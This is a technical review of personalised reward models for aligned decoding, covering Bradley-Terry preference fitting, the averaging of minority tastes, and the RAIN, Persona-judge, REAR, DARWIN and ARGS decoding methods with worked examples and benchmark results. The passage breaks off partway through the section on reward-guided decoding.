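# Customised reward models for personal preferences in aligned decoding

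## Decoding, reward models and the problem of averaged preferences

Aligned decoding is a family of methods for steering a large language model as it generates text, without changing its weights. The frozen model is called the base model. A separate function scores possible continuations, and higher-scoring ones are more likely to appear in the answer. In most recent methods, the score comes from a reward model, which takes a piece of text and returns a number estimating how much people prefer it. Developers usually fit one reward model to the pooled choices of many people. A personal reward model instead returns scores that depend on the user, so the same base model can answer different people differently.

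### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a raw score to every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example in *The Token Not Taken*, in which a customer-support assistant receives the words "refund order please" and has only four possible next tokens. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. Softmax gives these options probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, respectively.

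Decoding turns such probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so this assistant would look up the order every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the assistant would escalate the case about one time in five. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. In the same example, the leading option's probability rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at 2.0. Under any of these rules, the selected token is added to the context, and the model computes new scores for the next token.

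An early token therefore affects everything after it. A reply that opens with "Dear Sir" will continue differently from one that opens with "Hey". A decoder can't try every possibility, because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count. A method that looks for the answer a user would like best must either choose from a small sample of complete answers or judge unfinished text during generation. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens* that greedy decoding can miss a very probable word when it can only be reached through a less probable one. A steering method that judges unfinished text one token ahead can miss a well-liked answer for the same reason.

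### Retraining and steering

The standard way to make a language model follow people's preferences changes its weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They first trained the model on roughly 10,000 instructions with good answers. They then fitted a reward model to comparisons between answers, using 33,000 prompts, and finally adjusted the language model on another 31,000 prompts so that its answers earned higher rewards. Such training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. By 2026 the leading models were going through many such rounds. The result is still one set of weights for everybody, and adapting the model to a different preference requires another training run.

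Steering applies the preference during decoding, without changing the model's weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) divides the methods into those that sample several complete responses and keep the one with the highest reward, and those that use an auxiliary score to shift the next-token probabilities. Both let the operator swap the score between requests, which makes decoding attractive for personalisation.

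Steering a model during decoding avoids the large one-time computation of retraining but adds some computation to every answer. Wang and colleagues present decoding methods as the efficient option, and they are more efficient than retraining a model with tens of billions of weights. But Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that computing rewards in real time often adds significant overhead, which makes such methods hard to scale where many users expect fast replies.

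### Training a reward model from pairs of answers

The raw material is a set of choices. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a small output layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, and adjust the whole until the chosen answers tend to score above the rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, links the scores to the choices:

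P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y2))

Here y1 and y2 are two answers to the same prompt, r(y1) and r(y2) are the model's rewards for them, and P is the probability that a person picks y1. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. P is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when r(y1) is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3.

The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would not change them. A reward of 4.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and the raw scores of two separately trained reward models do not share a zero point.

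Training minimises the average of −ln P over the recorded choices, where P is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. A prediction made with probability 0.95 adds a loss of 0.05 if it is right and 3.0 if it is wrong, so confident errors raise the average heavily. The formula also allows for noise, such as when someone who mostly likes short answers picks a long one. However, a group of people who disagree, each of them perfectly consistent, produces the same mixed record as one person who wavers.

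### What a shared reward does to disagreement

Take two answers with the same content, one formal and one casual, and a population in which every user has a firm taste for one or the other. Let p be the share who prefer the formal answer, and d the reward gap in its favour. The average training loss is

−p ln(sigmoid(d)) − (1 − p) ln(1 − sigmoid(d))

and it is smallest where sigmoid(d) = p, which means d = ln(p / (1 − p)). If half the users prefer each style, the gap is zero. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, use the same pair of styles to show how a shared reward fails both camps: it rates as equal two answers about which no user is neutral. If three quarters prefer the formal answer, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

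| Share preferring formal | Learned reward gap | Users who get the wrong style if the top score wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | half, whichever way the tie falls |
| 60% | 0.41 | 40% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 25% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 10% |

A reward gap of 1.10 correctly describes the crowd, since it predicts that a user drawn at random will prefer the formal answer with probability 0.75. But it is a poor guide to what any one person should receive. A decoder that returns the top-scoring answer will give everyone the formal one, so the quarter of users who prefer the other answer will get the wrong style on every request. More data from the same crowd will not help them, because it will only make the estimate of 1.10 more precise.

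Averaging preferences fails more users when they differ on several traits. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, observes that a user can be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style all at once. Far more users are in the minority on at least one trait. If three independent traits each split 75 to 25, only 42% of users (0.75 cubed) share the majority preference on all three, and the other 58% get something they did not want.

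Pooling choices also discards how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the identity of the person choosing as "hidden context", meaning information that affects the choice but that the reward model isn't given. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins against the alternatives. Their example is a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten, the average user is 1.2 units better off. But an answer that includes the information loses four comparisons in five, so the fitted model scores it 1.39 lower than an answer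 that leaves it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no algorithm can always recover average benefit from choices with hidden context, however many choices it has, so the limit lies in comparison data and not in one training method. They also show that pooling is harmless if disagreement scatters people's valuations of every answer in the same way, because the shared ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Their remedy is to have the reward model output a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. This can flag an answer as contested, but it does not identify which users hold which view.

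How much this matters in practice is debatable. Gârbacea considers the objection that models trained on pooled preferences already serve hundreds of millions of people well enough, and answers that satisfied users have never seen the alternative. This is a fair reason why satisfaction figures cannot settle the question, but it does not show that the gains from personal rewards are large.

### Fine-grained preferences

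The preferences at issue are mostly about how an answer is delivered, including its length, tone, formatting and assumed level of expertise. When the model drafts text in a user's name, they also include that person's voice. Gârbacea considers style, tone, verbosity, format and expertise clearly fit to personalise, but would keep factual accuracy the same for everyone.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated such tastes from about 115,000 comparisons on Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous answers from two models. Users valued accuracy most. Format also mattered, but users disagreed about it. The average user slightly favours a table, while 42% would rather not have one. Experiments often use much simpler sets of preferences. P-SOUPS, a widely used synthetic dataset, has two opposing options for each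 of three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style), which makes eight types of user (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *When Personalization Meets Reality*).

Real users move between types. An expert and a beginner want different explanations of the same concept, and the same person may want different things on different days. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalisation during decoding, reports that a user's preferences can differ across prompts and topics. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of personal assistants, lets each attribute, such as tone and formality, have different settings for work and private life. Fradkin and colleagues give the case of someone who usually likes detailed explanations but asks for a short one today. A personal reward that records only "likes long answers" from past choices will miss the exception in today's prompt, so the score has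 to depend on the prompt as well as on the user.

### Where a user's preferences can enter

Developers can adapt a language model's output to one person's preferences by retraining the model on that person's data, writing the preferences into the prompt, or building them into the score used in decoding.

The simplest form of retraining would give each user a private copy of the model. At two bytes per weight, a copy of a 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes. The practical version gives each user an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compare such methods in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, where one established method keeps 4.19 million extra weights per user. *MTA* (2025), a paper on merging adapters, notes that storing and training one adapter per user takes resources that grow in line with the number of users.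 At 1,024 users, Sui and colleagues report 18 to 22 gigabytes for two adapter methods, against 151 megabytes for their own design, which shares nearly everything across users and fits only eight numbers to each person. Their design also had the best average scores on all six of their tasks, so users may be able to share most of what a private adapter stores.

Storage alone is not a decisive objection to giving each user an adapter. A million adapters of about 20 megabytes each would take up about 20 terabytes, and Gârbacea cites S-LoRA, a system that serves thousands of adapters at once from a single graphics processor. The harder problems are training an adapter separately for each person and getting enough data to do it. Xie and colleagues note that one user's interactions are often too few for meaningful learning. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*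 (2026) finds training-based personalisation most suitable where data are sufficient and the customisation justifies the expense. A separate reward model for every user has the same problems, because a reward model is normally a language model with an extra output layer.

The prompt is the easiest place to apply a user's preferences, and it works well enough to compete with the other methods. Fradkin and colleagues wrote each user's estimated tastes into an instruction for one strong model. The resulting answers beat that model's ordinary answers 68% of the time. Picking the best response for each user from ten different models won 65% of the time, and picking from a pool of ordinary and instructed answers won 77%. These figures are predictions from a fitted model of users' choices on 100 prompts, not live votes, and a taste for links accounted for a large part of the gain from instructions.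 Writing the instruction also requires knowing what the user likes.

Asking users what they value is only a partial solution. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated 29,347 responses. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, but their general priorities among qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety did not predict how much weight they gave it.

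A score used in decoding can be fitted to people's choices, so users don't have to describe their tastes and the base model doesn't have to change. The base model can score its own drafts, as in the early method RAIN, or a separate reward model can score them. That reward model can represent the pooled preferences of many people or the preferences of one person. A personal score avoids averaging away minority tastes, but it has to be estimated from one person's choices, while a shared score draws on everyone's. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much weight people give to several concrete features, most of all length. They also found that a median of six conversations per person was too little to estimate those weights well.

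## How a model steers its own output by self-evaluation

In self-evaluation, the base model drafts a piece of text and then answers a question about it, such as whether it is harmful. The answer becomes the score that guides decoding, so developers need neither a reward model nor a set of recorded preferences. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) built an early method of this kind, RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference), and tested it mainly on safety. It relies on the premise that a model can often recognise a suitable answer even when it would not write that answer first. Two later methods, Persona-judge and REAR, apply the same premise to individual preferences.

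### Drafting, judging and rewinding

RAIN explores ahead before committing to any tokens, whereas ordinary decoding keeps every token it generates. RAIN arranges token sets, which are short runs of consecutive tokens, in a tree. The root is the text written so far, and each path from the root is a possible continuation.

A round starts at the root, where the base model has sampled several candidate token sets. The search moves to the candidate with the highest value of

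v + c · u, where u = p · √N / (1 + n)

Here v is the average score of the drafts that have passed through the candidate, p is the candidate's probability under the base model, n is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all candidates at that point in the tree. The bonus u favours probable text that the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts, and Li and colleagues used 2 throughout. Before the first visit every bonus is zero, and the search takes the most probable candidate.

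Suppose the search has visited candidate A once and obtained a score of −1. It has not yet tried candidate B, whose value is still 0. N is therefore 1.

| Candidate | p | v | n | u | v + 2u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −1 | 1 | 0.6 × 1 / 2 = 0.3 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 × 1 / 1 = 0.3 | 0.6 |

The search explores B, although B is only half as probable as A. If A had scored +1 instead, it would have led 1.6 to 0.6 and the search would have returned to it. Even if A scored +1 every time, B's growing bonus would overtake A's total after A's sixth visit, and the search would then explore B.

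The search applies the formula again at each level of the tree until it reaches a token set with no continuations. The base model then judges everything written up to that point. The safety prompt gives it two options for the assistant's response, (A) harmless and (B) harmful. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. RAIN repeats the prompt with the labels swapped and averages the two scores. A model that picks (A) regardless of the text therefore scores +1 once and −1 once, for an average of 0.

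RAIN adds the new score to the average v of every token set on the path. It also passes a fraction of the score to neighbouring candidates with a similar meaning, which saves some visits. The base model then samples new token sets to follow the one it has just judged, and the search returns to the root for another round.

After a minimum number of rounds, RAIN checks whether the value of the most-visited candidate next to the root has reached a threshold. If it has, RAIN permanently adds the candidate to the answer. If not, the search continues up to a maximum number of rounds, then adds the most-visited candidate regardless of its value. The procedure repeats from the new position until the answer is complete. The search uses the model's judgement only as a numerical score, so an outside reward model could provide the score without any other change to the search.

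### Results with the models of 2023

Li and colleagues tested RAIN on Anthropic's HH dataset of conversations, in which many prompts invite a harmful reply. GPT-4 classified the responses as harmless or harmful. On LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta with 30 billion weights, RAIN raised the share of harmless responses from 82% to 97% without reducing helpfulness. Ten people checked responses from LLaMA-2 13B and largely agreed with GPT-4. They rated 96.6% of the responses harmless with RAIN and 89.5% without it.

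A cruder way to use self-evaluation is to generate 500 separate answers and keep the one the model itself rates best. The table compares the two approaches. Its second column shows how often the model's judgement of harm matched GPT-4's.

| Model | Accuracy of self-evaluation | Harmless: ordinary decoding | Harmless: best of 500, self-chosen | Harmless: RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
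| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

The self-evaluations were 52% accurate, barely better than chance, and choosing randomly among 500 answers is no better than taking the first one. RAIN still gained about five points on both 7B models. Some of that gain may have come from the search favouring probable text, since p is part of the bonus. The 30B result is stronger evidence for the method, because using the same judge to guide the search during generation helped far more than using it only to choose among finished answers.

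Self-evaluation accuracy rose steeply with model size, reaching 84% for LLaMA 65B and 98% for LLaMA-2 70B. On two much smaller models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, RAIN did no better than ordinary decoding. The search took between 3.78 times (LLaMA-2 70B) and 4.36 times (LLaMA 30B) as long as ordinary decoding. It added less time on the safer models, presumably because their drafts passed the threshold sooner.

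These models are now several generations old, so we can infer little from their accuracy figures about a leading model of 2026. RAIN's division of labour still applies, with the judging prompt setting the goal and the search pursuing it. RAIN learns its goal only from that prompt, so a new goal needs only new wording. When Li and colleagues used the search to produce positive film reviews, the share of positive reviews from LLaMA 7B rose from 62% to 82%. A written preference about tone can therefore steer the search just as a rule about harm can.

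### Weak judges and biased judges

RAIN can fail in two ways. The judge may be too weak to apply a clear standard, as the 7B models were, or it may be competent but have no information about what a particular user wants. A stronger model helps only with the first problem, because general ability doesn't reveal whether a given user likes tables.

Weak self-evaluation is the easier problem to fix. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) reports that base models already have much of the ability to predict how an outside judge will score their open-ended answers, and that training on about 160 unique samples is enough to bring it out. A model with this ability can rerank its own answers without consulting the judge. The training changes the model's weights, so this is not aligned decoding in the strict sense. But the result suggests that a model can contain more information about an answer's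 quality than its direct judgment shows, which is also the reason for building rankers that read the base model's hidden states.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that stronger models overestimate their own accuracy. One model's judgements gave it a 73% win rate against other models, when its real win rate was 66%. The larger models were better judges overall, but their accuracy fell sharply when their own answer was wrong.

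Part of this apparent self-preference may be an artefact. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) shows that a judge's uncertainty can make it appear to favour its own answers, and corrects for this with a matched control group. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank each answer gets from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer gets from outside judges, so that a model does not count as biased just because it writes good answers.

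A model's general bias towards its own writing matters less when it steers its own output than when it judges a contest between models. Every candidate in RAIN's tree comes from the same base model, so a bonus that applies equally to all of them cancels out when the search compares them. The bonus could still end the search too early by pushing scores over the stopping threshold. Failing to detect particular mistakes is worse, because the model then scores a flawed draft as highly as a sound one, and more searching will not separate them.

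### A judge without information about the user

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a competent judge predicts a person's choices when it knows nothing about that person. In the study, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of responses from HH, the dataset RAIN used, and chose A, B or neutral. Language models with no information about the annotator matched that person's choice 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness, compared with 33% for random guessing. An annotator disagreed with the majority label on roughly a fifth of the items, so even for harmlessness there was no single standard that a better judge could apply.

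The obvious remedy is to put the user's preferences into the judging prompt. He and colleagues added up to eight of the annotator's earlier judgements, and in some versions the annotator's spoken reasons for them. Their recommended configuration used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and eight judgements with reasons, and it raised accuracy from 48% to 58% on harmlessness and from 50% to 56% on helpfulness. Across the whole experiment, examples from a different annotator worked less well than the person's own, so some of the gain was specific to the individual.

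It was also modest. The method did not reliably beat a rule that always guesses the person's most frequent choice, which for many annotators was "neutral" on harmlessness. It did pick up some real disagreement, matching the person's choice a little over a third of the time on items where the annotator departed from the majority. Predicting the majority label would have been wrong on all of those items. Switching between the four models in the study made little difference, which fits the view that the judges lacked information more than skill. Nobody retested the annotators, so it is unclear how often they would have made the same choices again.

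A description of the user is easier to obtain than past judgements with reasons, but model judges have performed poorly with it. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found low agreement between people's own choices and those of a model given only a short persona, and attributed this to the personas being too sparse. Where the model expressed high certainty, its accuracy reached 80%. A decoder could therefore apply a personal judgement only when the model is confident.

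Richer profiles have not solved this problem either. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers the user selects, and interviewed 21 people who tried it. They then had language models predict which outputs had satisfied these users. The models never did better than always guessing the most common rating. This baseline was strong because users were satisfied with 73% of the profiles, suggested actions and reports, but a model that cannot identify the outputs that disappoint users is of little use for steering.

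### Persona-judge: accepting and rejecting tokens

*Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the similarly named work by He and colleagues, moved self-judgement from whole drafts to single tokens. One base model runs under two prompts, each with a different preference, such as "vivid" and "creative". It drafts a few tokens under the first prompt, then judges them by the probabilities it gives them under the second, without answering any question.

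Let q be a drafted token's probability under the draft prompt and p its probability under the judge prompt. The method keeps the token if p is at least as large as q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the judge prompt than under the draft prompt, in proportion to the difference. The rule comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by using a small one to draft its output.

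In a simple example, a reply can open only with "Hey" or "Dear". A casual draft prompt gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a formal judge prompt gives 0.3 and 0.7. The method drafts "Hey" 80% of the time and keeps it with probability 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, so 30% of replies open with "Hey". It replaces the rejected "Hey" drafts, which make up 50% of all replies, with "Dear". Another 20% already started with "Dear", so 70% of replies open that way, and the final proportions match the probabilities under the judge prompt.

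Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for any pair of distributions. It follows that if the two roles stay fixed, the draft preference has no influence on the finished text. An operator could get the same result by prompting the model with the judge's preference and sampling as usual. The full method swaps the roles after each block of tokens, so short stretches written to one preference alternate with short stretches written to the other. This differs from using a single prompt that lists both preferences. The experiments also used greedy decoding among the top candidates, and the proof does not strictly apply there because it assumes random sampling.

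The reported gains are uneven. On the P-SOUPS data, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average of four reward-model scores for helpfulness and harmlessness was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the base model and 0.90 with fixed roles. Nearly all of the improvement came from one helpfulness score, which rose from 1.06 to 1.29, while the two harmlessness scores hardly moved. The result also depended on draft length. Four-token drafts gave the 0.93, but two-token drafts gave 0.82 and five-token drafts gave 0.84, both lower than the base model, which looks more like noise than a well-understood optimum.

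Comparisons with ordinary prompting favour the method more clearly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran nine small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, on two sets of prompts and asked GPT-4 to compare the results on nine traits. Averaged over the traits, Persona-judge beat a direct prompt with the same preferences in 65% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the prompts. It was weaker on correctness, winning fewer than half of those comparisons on P-SOUPS with three of the nine models. Adding preferences took little extra time, with 8.8 seconds for one trait and 9.1 for three. The paper acknowledges that quality depends on how well the base model can recognise a preference, which is the same weak-judge problem that RAIN has.

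### REAR: a reward from two sets of probabilities

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, also read the judgement from the model's probabilities, but they use it to rank answers. The name is short for realignment reward. For each candidate answer, the method adds up the logarithms of its token probabilities twice, once with the user's preference in the prompt and once with the question alone. Call the totals L1 (with the preference) and L0 (without it). The score is

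S = (1 − λ) · L0 + λ · L1 = L0 + λ · (L1 − L0)

L0 measures how well the answer fits the question. The preference reward, L1 − L0, measures how much more probable the answer becomes when the preference is added to the prompt, and λ sets the reward's weight. At λ = 1, the score is the answer's ordinary log-probability under the full prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use λ = 20 by default, which greatly magnifies any effect the preference has.

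In the paper's example, a user asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer recommending a quiz game has L0 = −40 and L1 = −42, because the preference makes it less likely, while an answer recommending a study group has L0 = −44 and L1 = −43. At λ = 1, the preference narrows the quiz game's lead, but the quiz game still wins by −42 to −43. At λ = 20, the study group wins by −24 to −80.

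The score is derived from reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. After full training, the model's log-probabilities give the reward it maximises, apart from a scale factor and some terms that depend only on the position in the text. Summed over a whole answer, those terms reduce to a constant that is the same for every candidate, so they don't affect the ranking. The preference reward is defined as the difference between the rewards implied by the two prompts. Only experiments can show whether this difference tracks what users like.

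The main tests used PrefEval, a benchmark of conversations in which the model has to respect a user's preferences. Users state the preference in one part and only imply it in another, and a third part is multiple choice. The tests also used Multifaceted Bench, which scores answers against criteria written for each request. The main base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers. REAR chose among 16 complete answers or guided a tree search with a similar budget. Another baseline used the kind of judging found in RAIN. It showed the base model the preference and each of 16 answers, asked whether the response was a preferred one, and ranked the answers by how strongly the model favoured "Yes".

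| Test | Ordinary answer | Best of 16, yes/no judging | Best of 16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, stated preference | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| PrefEval, multiple choice | 71.5 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| PrefEval, implied preference | 12.0 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| PrefEval, stated preference (Llama-3.1-8B) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 78.4 | 86.4 |

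Reading the preference from the probabilities worked better than asking for a yes/no verdict on PrefEval, but the two methods performed almost equally on Multifaceted Bench. The comparison may slightly understate how well a yes/no judge can work. The judge's prompt included the preference as background, but the question defined a preferred response as one that is helpful, harmless and accurate in following instructions. A question about the preference itself might have produced better verdicts.

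When used to choose among complete answers, REAR beat Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B, a shared outside reward model about the size of the base model, on three of four tasks. It was also faster, because it needs only one extra pass over each finished answer. Best of 16 with REAR took 14 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 20 times for yes/no judging and 23.5 times for Skywork. The tree search had the best scores in the table but took 48 times as long as ordinary decoding.

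As λ grows, answers respect the preference more but become less helpful. On PrefEval's stated preferences, best of 16 peaked at 74.1 with λ = 20 and fell to 71.4 with λ = 50. Zhang, Wang and colleagues checked the setting on separate validation data, where 20 was again the best value in most cases, so the main results do not depend on careful tuning. The right balance could still differ between users, and the method cannot find it for each person.

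### What the user still has to state

Both methods take the preference as text, so they need no preference data. Persona-judge needs the name or description of each trait, and REAR needs a passage that it can include in one prompt and leave out of the other. The text does not have to be detailed. In a test on mathematics problems, where the "preference" was an instruction about how to work, a one-line version gave 81.8% correct answers and a detailed one 82.6%. But the text does have to be relevant. An instruction to act as a fiction writer gave 74.8%, about the same as ordinary decoding at 74.6%.

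Scores fall when the preference is hard to find. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, REAR's best result was 77.7 when users stated what they wanted and 19.1 when they only implied it. Scores also fall when the preference is stated long before the question. With twenty unrelated turns in between, ordinary decoding scored 6.7 and REAR's tree search scored 16.6. REAR more than doubled the score, but it was amplifying a signal that the base model had nearly lost. An assistant could avoid this by storing the preference and placing it next to each question, but it would have to identify which remark to store.

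People also don't always describe their own tastes accurately, as Chen and colleagues found. If a user asks for "creative" answers but regularly picks the plain one, both methods will still produce creative answers, because neither adjusts its score to the user's choices. An operator could put those choices into the prompt, as He and colleagues did, but their judges' accuracy levelled off after about four examples.

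## Replacing self-evaluation with a separate reward model

A personal reward model, fitted to the user's past choices, can replace the base model's self-evaluation in RAIN. Let r_u(x, y) be the reward that user u's model gives to draft y in reply to prompt x. Even after this model is fitted, using it to guide decoding is difficult, because a search designed for one kind of score can fail with another, and because developers train most reward models only on finished answers.

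### Swapping the judge in RAIN

The reward r_u(x, y) replaces the base model's own evaluation of each draft, and the steps of RAIN's search can stay the same.

Nobody appears to have published work combining RAIN with personal reward models, so the combination described here is assembled from parts that were tested separately. The survey by Xie and colleagues lists RAIN among prompting methods and puts methods that use external rewards in a different group. RAIN's base model evaluates its own output, so *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) is mistaken in describing RAIN as a search that prunes with a reward model.

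The first problem is the scale of the scores. RAIN adds a draft's average score to an exploration bonus, and the balance between them is based on scores from −1 to +1. A Bradley-Terry reward has no fixed zero and no upper limit. In the earlier example, candidates A and B had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and when every draft through A scored +1, the search turned to B after A's sixth visit. If every draft through A earned a raw reward of 4.2, the search would turn to B only after the 53rd visit. If every draft earned −4.2, the search would try all the other candidates before returning to A, even if −4.2 was the best reward available, because untried candidates start at 0.

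One way to rescale the reward is

score = 2 · sigmoid(r_u(x, y) − b) − 1

where b is a baseline, such as the reward of an ordinary answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid term is the probability that the user prefers the draft to that ordinary answer. The score is therefore 0 for a draft the user would like equally well, 0.46 for a draft whose reward is 1 higher, and 0.91 for one whose reward is 3 higher. The drawback is that the curve flattens at the top. Drafts that beat the baseline by 5 and by 7 score 0.987 and 0.998, so the search hardly separates them, although the user would pick the better one 88% of the time. Dividing the rewards by their typical spread before applying the formula would reduce this problem.

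The stopping threshold also has to change, because a level chosen for judging harm doesn't carry over to preferences about tone. With a threshold of 0.46 on the new scale, the search stops early only if it finds a draft that the user would prefer to the ordinary answer at least about 73% of the time. That may suit a user with strong preferences. But if a user hardly cares about style, r_u gives nearly the same reward to every draft, so no candidate reaches 0.46 and the search runs for the maximum number of rounds at every position with almost no benefit. An operator could instead set the threshold separately for each user, for example at the level that one ordinary draft in ten reaches.

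A separate reward model also needs extra memory. Li and colleagues point out that RAIN needs no more memory than ordinary decoding, because it has no separate judge. A reward model with 7 billion weights adds about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That is a tenth of what a 70-billion-weight base model occupies, but it doubles the memory needed for the weights of a 7-billion-weight one. Judging could take less time, though, because RAIN has the base model judge each draft twice, while a reward model reads it once and may be much smaller. A separate judge would also help small base models, whose judgements of harm were barely better than chance.

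The most similar method that has been tested is *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a search built for a large frozen model. Its rule for choosing a candidate is almost the same as RAIN's, but with a larger exploration bonus where the base model is uncertain. It scores a partial text by how much more probable the text is under a small model tuned to preferences than under an untuned copy of that model. The search passes the best score up the tree, whereas RAIN passes the average, because the aim is to find one excellent answer and a few poor continuations do no harm. On a summarisation task, this method raised Llama3-8B's mean reward from 1.89 to 2.19. The preferences were shared rather than personal, but the result shows that an outside score can guide this type of search.

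### DARWIN: a tree search with a shared outside reward

Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Darwin*, tested a search that uses an ordinary reward model throughout. The base model first rewrites the user's prompt in five ways, by rephrasing it or adding detail, and writes the first 40 tokens of an answer to each. The reward model then scores the five partial answers against the original prompt, so a rewrite that changes the subject should score low. DARWIN keeps the three best partial answers and replaces the other two with randomly chosen copies of these. It adds another 40 tokens to each and repeats the comparison until the answers are complete. Another cycle can start from the rewritten prompts that did best.

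DARWIN uses rewards only to rank drafts. Adding 100 to every reward or doubling them all would leave the ranking unchanged, so DARWIN doesn't need the rescaling that RAIN would. An operator could use a personal reward model in DARWIN as is, although Hung and colleagues used one shared model for everyone.

They evaluated the method on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's answers. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a win rate corrected for length. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 15 drafts for each of the last four methods.

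| Method | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.3% | 26.0% | not reported |
| Best of 15 complete answers | 30.7% | 29.9% | 2,023 |
| Overwriting weak drafts, original prompt | 27.2% | 32.6% | 1,715 |
| Rewritten prompts, best complete answer | 32.4% | 26.7% | 2,472 |
| DARWIN (rewriting and overwriting) | 33.9% | 30.5% | 2,211 |

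DARWIN beat the best of 15 complete answers by 3.2 points on the plain win rate, but by only 0.6 points after correcting for length. DARWIN's prompt rewriting produced longer answers, which won more often only before the correction. Its other component, overwriting weak drafts, produced shorter answers and did best on the corrected win rate. Neither win rate would be the right test of a personal reward, because some users want long answers and others want short ones.

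Retraining still did better on this model. DPO (direct preference optimisation), which adjusts a model's weights using pairs of chosen and rejected answers, reached 37.9% before the correction and 40.3% after it. Hung and colleagues also found that DARWIN needs a strong reward model to work well. This is a concern for personalisation because a reward model fitted to one person's few choices will usually be weaker than one fitted to many people's choices.

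The early comparisons had the most influence. The rewritten prompt that eventually won a cycle was more likely to rank among the leaders at the first comparison than at later ones. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* criticises DARWIN and similar methods for spreading their effort evenly over the answer, and this finding supports the criticism. A search for a personal style might work better if most of its drafts were spent on the opening, which sets the tone.

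### Adding a reward to each token's score

Reward-guided decoding influences every token and needs no tree. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, introduced a widely used version with a shared reward. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, write its score with a personal one:

score(token) = log p(token) + λ · r_u(text so far + token)

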